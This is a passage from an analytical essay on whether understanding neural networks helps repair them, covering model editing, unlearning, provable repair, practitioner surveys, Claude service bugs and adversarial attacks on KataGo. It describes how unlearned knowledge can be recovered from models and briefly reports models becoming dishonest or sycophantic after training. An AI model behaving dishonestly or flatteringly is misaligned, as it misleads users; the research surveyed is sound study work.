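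Facts keep changing, so a developer may need thousands of edits. In the two-number example, she might notice that the first edit moved (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4) and use a second edit to restore it. With C still equal to the identity, the second edit succeeds but partly undoes the first, because (1, 0) now maps to (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1).

Solving for both requirements together gives W = [0 0.75; 1 0.25], which satisfies both exactly. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to long sequences of edits. Its method keeps a running summary of the earlier keys, so that in principle each new edit gives the same weights as making all the edits at once.

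They also explain why other methods fail. If a method doesn't account for earlier edits, the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If it protects earlier keys but doesn't correct the earlier changes, the weights can still grow logarithmically. With the new method, the weights stay below a fixed limit. In experiments, methods that didn't account for earlier edits typically failed after a few hundred edits, while those that protected earlier keys lasted for thousands. The failures affected general language ability as well as the edited facts.

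After 10,000 edits with the new method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave the intended answer 91.3 per cent of the time on one benchmark. It scored 70.5 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 72.5 per cent after the first 1,000 edits. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0 per cent of reworded questions, and its score for preserving answers to unrelated questions was 8.8 per cent, down from 11.3 per cent after 1,000 edits. How much damage these low scores show depends on how the unedited model would have done, but they are a reason not to treat general benchmarks as proof that an edit was harmless.

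Here, understanding how edits accumulate led to a better repair method. But the explanation concerns the arithmetic of the updates, and the researchers did not need to know what each weight meant.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

ROME's success seemed to support the assumption that finding where a model stores a fact tells an engineer where to edit it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layers to edit. They added random noise to the subject's name so that the model could no longer give the answer, then restored the original activity in one place at a time. If restoring a layer's activity brought the answer back, they took this as evidence that the layer helped to recall the fact.

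In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact helps to identify the best layer to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. They traced each fact, tried to edit it at several layers, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the standard place to edit, success was slightly lower for facts with stronger tracing results there (a correlation of −0.13).

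ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these experiments, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation, even though knowing where a fact is would be expected to help to erase it.

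They suggest that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Similarly, if the tax calculator's table of rates contains an error, a programmer can correct the table or adjust the final total. Both changes give the right total, so the success of the second doesn't show that the error was in the final step.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a broader behaviour, truthfulness. They used probes to select 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention, changing these heads made the model more truthful than changing 16 random ones. When they optimised the intervention for each set, random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time. For five of them, changing that head alone gave nearly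 the full improvement, and none of the five had scored highly on the probes.

These findings cast serious doubt on the assumption that understanding a model leads to repair. Engineers often test an explanation by changing the part it identifies, but the change may work even if the explanation is wrong. Even a correct account of where a model stores a fact may not help them choose where to edit.

The main reply is that researchers had looked for the wrong part and used too easy a test of success. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that tracing effects on the output does not help. They argue that it tends to find the parts that turn a fact into an answer, not the earlier parts that look the fact up. Changing only the later parts would be like adjusting the tax calculator's total while leaving the wrong rate in the table for other routines to use.

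They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to identify the sport and noted where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then changed the facts by fine-tuning only those layers. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning the layers that tracing had chosen, random parts of the model, or the whole model.

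All the comparisons used the same facts and training method, but only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy was more than 40 per cent higher than that of the alternatives. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original answers for half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the old information after edits guided by tracing, and about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers.

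This is some of the best evidence for the diagnosis, because knowledge of how a model recalls facts led to a more lasting repair. It also fits the results of Hase and colleagues, who mostly measured whether an edit changed the answer, which can be done by editing almost any layer. The benefit was smaller when Guo, Syed and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research concerns simple facts, because they have a clear subject and answer. No one yet knows whether a habit such as flattery has anything like a lookup layer.

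### Making a model forget

A developer may want to remove knowledge altogether, for example because it is private or dangerous. Researchers call this unlearning. The ideal result is the model that training would have produced without the unwanted material. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* that common methods are designed to produce other results, such as a refusal or a lower probability for the original answer. A model that had never seen a person's private records might still guess their nationality from their name, so training the existing model to refuse would not reproduce that guess.

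Training a model to stop giving an answer also doesn't require it to lose the information. Suppose the last layer calculates scores for two possible words from two hidden numbers:

score of first word = 2h₁ + h₂

score of second word = h₁ + h₂

The model's probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is h₁. Its outputs therefore show nothing about h₂, even if h₂ contains the private information. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a model's outputs can reveal almost nothing about a secret while its internal activity still contains it.

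Researchers trained new output layers to read the internal activity of models that had undergone unlearning, a process meant to remove specific information. On three benchmarks, these layers recovered substantial information even when the models' ordinary answers suggested it was gone. Some of this apparent recovery could come from guessing, so the best baseline would be a model never trained on the material.

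Retraining can also reveal hidden knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models then regained most of their lost accuracy on other facts, which they could not have worked out from the ones used in retraining. The unlearning methods had apparently made the information harder to reach without removing much of it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) explains that small changes near a model's output can make it fail a test while the underlying features remain intact. It also reports one case of forgetting that seemed irreversible and did not ruin the model, so real removal may sometimes be possible.

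A model can also reproduce a removed fact by inferring it from other facts. If a developer removes the fact that Anna is Ben's sister but leaves the facts about who their parents are, the model can still infer the relationship. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes research on this problem. Blocking the inference requires removing enough related knowledge, so the developer has to decide how much useful knowledge to give up.

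Repairs that do not change the weights have a similar limitation. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that filtering a model's reasoning or changing its activity during use preserves general ability, but may hide information without removing it. Hiding the old answer is enough for the bank's tax figure, but not for dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights are public, because anyone can remove a filter or train the model further.

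Weak understanding makes this kind of repair harder to check, because engineers who test only a model's answers may be unable to tell whether unwanted information has been removed or only suppressed. Better access to the internals has also led to what may be a better method. Reisizadeh and colleagues train the model so that extra output layers cannot read the unwanted information, and report that this method withstands retraining better than the others they tested.

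### Repairs with a guarantee

Some methods can prove that a repair works on the inputs an engineer specifies. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the engineer can either list individual inputs with their required outputs or give a requirement for every input in a region. The method for regions works only on networks whose output is made of straight-line pieces, as it is when each neuron replaces negative totals with 0.

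The small network used earlier to explain formal verification has this property. Its output is a − b, where a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1). Suppose the engineer now needs the output to stay at or below 0.8 for every x from 0 to 2. At present it reaches 1. She replaces the output with ca − db and looks for suitable weights c and d. Between 0 and 1, and again between 1 and 2, the output follows a straight line, so she has to check only the ends of the lines:

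| x | Repaired output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | c |
| 2 | 2c − d |

Setting c and d to 0.8 gives 0, 0.8 and 0.8, which proves that the repair works for the whole range. But the output at x = 0.5 has dropped from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the old output was acceptable. If another part of the system relied on that output, the proven repair has caused a regression. The engineer could prevent this by adding the original output at x = 0.5 to the specification, but only if she anticipated the problem.

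*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents REASSURE, a method meant to limit such damage. It adds a small patch network for the region around the failing input where the network is linear, and it guarantees that the effects elsewhere are limited. In the comparison of 16 methods, REASSURE took 13 seconds on the smallest network, but it could run on only two of the five networks because it needs at least three fully connected layers in a row.

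Language models are harder to repair with provable methods. Earlier provable methods for transformers changed only the final layer of a text classifier, which has few weights to adjust because the classifier often chooses among just two to five answers. *WARP* extends guaranteed repair to inner layers, but it still guarantees correct answers only for the examples used in the repair.

Provable repair, like formal verification, requires an exact statement of what the model must do, but no knowledge of what its weights mean. A developer who wanted a classifier to recognise flattery could guarantee the right label for 500 known examples, but not for flattery worded in ways she had not listed.

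## Rival explanations: specifications, data and ordinary software faults

Missing specifications may explain many of the problems attributed to weak understanding of trained models. For example, a developer who cannot define flattery precisely cannot prove that she has removed it from a chatbot, however well she understands the model. Bad data and ordinary software faults may explain other problems. If these three causes account for most of the problems, engineers would gain more from writing better requirements, checking their data and testing their code than from studying how models work.

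### What practitioners find difficult

The broadest evidence for missing specifications comes from people who build products with machine learning. In *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined 50 papers based on interviews or surveys of more than 4,758 of these people in total. They extracted 520 passages describing difficulties, sorted them into groups they all agreed on, and counted how many papers reported each difficulty.

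| Difficulty | Papers, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Testing and debugging models without specifications | 19 |
| Too little tooling and technical support | 19 |
| Turning vague business goals into measures of performance | 17 |
| Checking and improving data quality | 17 |
| Unrealistic expectations of machine learning | 17 |
| Complex dependencies and entanglement | 11 |
| Estimating time and effort | 7 |

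By contrast, the researchers cite only three papers for the complaint that low interpretability makes errors hard to explain. Judging by these figures, missing specifications seem to be a much more common problem than weak understanding.

However, Nahar and colleagues left out work that concerned only the model, such as problems with algorithms or the choice of training settings, where weak understanding would probably be most obvious. They also warn that a difficulty may have been present even if a paper doesn't mention it, because the papers addressed different questions.

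The group about missing specifications also includes rare cases that testers miss, wrong answers that raise no alarm, and the lack of a good coverage measure. One of its 19 papers is by Arpteg and colleagues, who blamed poor understanding of neural networks for the difficulty of debugging them. The count therefore can't show whether missing specifications or poor understanding matters more.

A smaller, more recent survey gives understanding more prominence. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 practitioners to choose their five biggest difficulties from a list. For fitting a model into a larger system, the most common choice was the lack of explanations for its outputs (20 votes). For models already in use, it was silent failure (19 votes), in which a model gives a wrong answer without an error message. Lack of transparency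 and unfamiliar data followed with 17 votes each. Nineteen practitioners said they learned of a model's problems from its users.

This survey is weak evidence too. The researchers recruited people through their contacts and online groups, and only 33 of the 85 who agreed to take part finished the questionnaire. The questionnaire did not offer missing specifications as an answer. The researchers were also evaluating their own set of safeguards, one of which explains outputs by estimating how much each input contributed. People who want that kind of explanation may not need an account of how the network works.

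### Checking models against a quality standard

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, used a different method that didn't depend on interviews. They started from SQuaRE, an international standard for the quality of software. It defines many aspects of quality by formulas, such as

functional correctness = 1 − (incorrect functions / functions considered)

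The researchers listed 366 quantities that appear in these formulas. For each one, they asked whether any of four characteristics of trained models would prevent an engineer from measuring it properly. The characteristics were missing requirements, missing design specifications, weak robustness and lack of transparency. They found a problem in 20 of the 1,464 combinations of quantity and characteristic. Missing requirements accounted for 8, weak robustness for 7, and the other two together for 5.

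Their example of a missing requirement comes from a car that should brake automatically for pedestrians. Pedestrians can be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, so engineers can't say exactly which people the system must recognise. Without an exact requirement, they can't count how many functions are incorrect. Weak robustness also makes the count uncertain, because a slight change to a picture may change the network's answer.

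The totals depend on the judgement of three people, who did not measure any actual systems. Every quantity has the same weight, so "Number of diagnostic functions useful for causal analysis" counts once, although difficulty in finding causes could cause a team more trouble than several of the other problems combined. Three quantities appear under both missing requirements and weak robustness. The standard's section on data covers information stored in a product, such as customers' addresses, and not training data, so the method could not show how much bad training data matters.

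The paper's proposed remedy is stronger evidence than its totals that engineers can write a useful specification without understanding the network. The remedy is to specify how often each driving condition should occur in the test data and how well the network must perform in each. In the paper's example, 60 per cent of the data come from daytime and 40 per cent from night, and the network must recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians by day and 85 per cent at night. If pedestrians are equally common in both, a network that just meets these requirements will recognise 88 per cent overall, as will one that recognises 96 per cent by day and only 76 per cent at night. The second network fails the specification because of its night-time result, which engineers can measure without looking inside the network.

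### Bad data

Data problems are equally plausible as a separate cause. The practitioners in the review by Nahar and colleagues put a lot of effort into cleaning and assembling data, often without help from experts who knew what the data meant. Seven papers reported difficulty keeping track of versions. Even with a good theory of neural networks, a team that didn't record which data it used can't tell which change to the data made a model less accurate.

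A careful reader could have caught some of the earlier data faults, such as the English prompts paired with Russian answers. But engineers can't always recognise bad data by reading it. The business-skills examples that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest looked ordinary. They were bad only because of what the model learned from them, which nobody had predicted. In such cases, weak understanding and bad data are not really rival explanations, because an engineer who understood training better would have had a reason to reject the examples.

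Some knowledge of how a model works can also help engineers find simple labelling errors. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that if a network's answer disagrees with the label but is based on a sensible part of the picture, the label may be wrong. For example, if a network classifies a picture as a cat because of the animal's face and the label is "dog", an engineer should check the label before retraining the network.

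### Two periods of faulty answers from Claude

Ordinary software can make a good model give bad answers. A chatbot needs software to load the weights, run them on chips, choose each word from the model's probabilities and decide what text the model receives. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison quoted, that "the model file never changes". Two later episodes showed that answers can change even when the model file doesn't.

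The first began in August 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped:

- A routing error connected with the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models for between four and nine days.
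- A bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The compiler bug occurred in a step that selects the model's most likely next tokens. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.05. If the software loses the top token, the user may see "Lyon" and conclude that the network is at fault, even though it calculated the probabilities correctly.

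According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the longest of the faults lasted from 5 August to 4 September and became worse on 29 August. The company said that detailed reports from users helped it isolate the bugs. In a report quoted by Willison (2025), it explained that its own evaluations had missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Mike Hearn, a commentator quoted by InfoQ, criticised the published test for the compiler bug because it only printed its outputs, and said there seemed to be no proper unit tests.

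Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, which makes such tests harder to write. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result even when there is no bug. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Engineers who compare results from two types of chip therefore have to decide how large a difference indicates a fault.

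The second episode concerned the coding tool Claude Code in March and April 2026. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In effect | Result |
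|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

Willison (2026) concluded that the models themselves did not cause the problems. But the three changes went wrong for different reasons, and only one was an ordinary bug.

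Anthropic knew that the lower default would make answers slightly less capable, but it misjudged how much intelligence users would give up for speed. This was a requirements problem. The deletion of old reasoning was a programming error. The software should have deleted the reasoning once, but after the hour had passed it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. As a result, the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

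The instruction to write less is better evidence for the diagnosis. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic had some reason for concern, because it already knew that writing more helped Claude Opus 4.7 on hard problems, but it didn't foresee how much harm a short instruction would do.

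### Why the faults took so long to find

The bug that deleted old reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole product. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Its engineers had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first they struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

A few bad answers to one user in a day are weak evidence that a model's behaviour has changed. Suppose a model normally gives a bad answer to 5 per cent of questions and a bug raises this to 10 per cent. Someone who asks 20 questions a day will get two bad answers a day on average with the bug and one without it. But even without the bug, about 26 per cent of such users will get at least two bad answers on a given day.

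Evaluations have the same problem when the loss is small. If a change lowers a score from 80 to 77 per cent, and each version answers a different random set of questions, an engineer needs about 2,900 questions per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Fewer questions are usually enough if both versions answer the same ones, but a small evaluation can still easily miss the drop.

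Even when engineers are certain that a model has failed, they can't trace the failure line by line to its source, as they could in the tax calculator. When Claude forgets something, the cause could be the weights, an unlucky choice of words, the instructions or text missing from the conversation. Models also forget things when all the software around them works. This difficulty in tracing failures supports the weaker form of the diagnosis, that poor understanding of trained models makes faults slow to find.

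But other causes could explain much of the delay. Two unrelated experiments made the 2026 bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. In both episodes, several faults with different symptoms overlapped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) notes that the symptoms varied with when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Any of these would slow the search for a bug in ordinary software.

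Anthropic's engineers could also rule out some causes without understanding the network. They immediately confirmed that the software running the model was unaffected, which left the product around it as the possible source. A record of the exact text sent to the model would have shown that its earlier reasoning was missing. When Anthropic later had models review the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Neither report compares this search with one by engineers who understood the model better, so it is unclear how much of the delay weak understanding caused.

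### Go programs with an exact specification

A vague goal cannot explain a failure in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them and try to control more of the board. The rules determine who has won, so a tester also has a perfect oracle.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. The researchers trained an adversary, a program that learned only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights.

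The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers stopped this by adding a written rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated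 its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

Amateur Go players could beat the adversary. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness.

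KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games against the new version at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two further defences. In one, they trained KataGo and its adversary in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods.

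| Go program | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After the nine rounds, the final program usually beat every earlier adversary, and one newly trained attack that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But no defence stopped every new attack. The December 2023 version also lost 91 per cent of games at 512 visits to an adversary that, instead of using rings, induced KataGo to give away two stones.

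The rival explanations fit KataGo's failures poorly. Its goal was specified exactly, it generated its own training games and so used no human labels that could be wrong, and nobody has traced the failures to a programming error. Missing examples could explain why the first ring attack worked. They explain less well why training on some rings gave so little protection against others, since people find the differences between the rings subtle and can defend against all of them about equally easily.

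Researchers also lacked a correct account of the cause. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. If so, a transformer might have avoided the problem, but a transformer lost too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training is the cause. Wang and colleagues had found that a few groups of neurons in one layer responded differently when a single stone broke the ring. They offered this as a lead for further study, but it did not lead them to a fix.

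The Go case is good evidence that exact goals and clean data are not enough to prevent failures, but it is weaker evidence that weak understanding caused them. The adversaries found the weakness without anyone understanding KataGo, so a better search for failures would have been enough to reveal it in testing. It is harder to judge whether understanding would help with repair. An engineer who knew exactly how KataGo evaluates a ring might be able to correct the fault, but it may be that this type of training can't teach the general rule. Tseng and colleagues propose more varied attacks and other ways of training, neither of which requires an explanation of the network.

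### Whether better understanding would supply the specifications

Supporters of the diagnosis can reply that specifications are often missing because nobody can list what a trained model might do. A programmer writing a tax calculator can go through its branches and decide what should happen in each. Before ChatGPT began to mention goblins, developers had no reason to write a rule about them. Kuwajima and colleagues attribute missing requirements partly to the wide variety of a model's inputs and outputs. If engineers could foresee more of a model's behaviour, they could write more of the rules in advance.

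The reply explains some gaps, but many goals would be vague whether or not the developer used machine learning. Nahar and colleagues found that some customers wanted to improve their business but couldn't say what a model would need to do. Some projects began with no clear goal. The researchers add that engineers of ordinary software would probably report many of the same difficulties, although machine learning seems to make them worse.

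Full transparency would not remove this vagueness. Researchers could read every weight in the genetic scores for eye pressure and still not know which score would work best in another population. A written rule does not guarantee a test either. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not check for it before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Filling in a missing specification therefore involves noticing that a behaviour needs a rule and deciding what the rule should be. Understanding the model helps only with the first. An engineer who can foresee what training will do is more likely to notice that a rule is needed. Once Goodfire's method had drawn attention to invented web links, for instance, a rule against them was easy to write. It is much harder to decide how far a chatbot should agree with an upset user, or how many wrong tax figures a bank should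 tolerate in 10,000 answers, and a complete account of the network would not settle either question.
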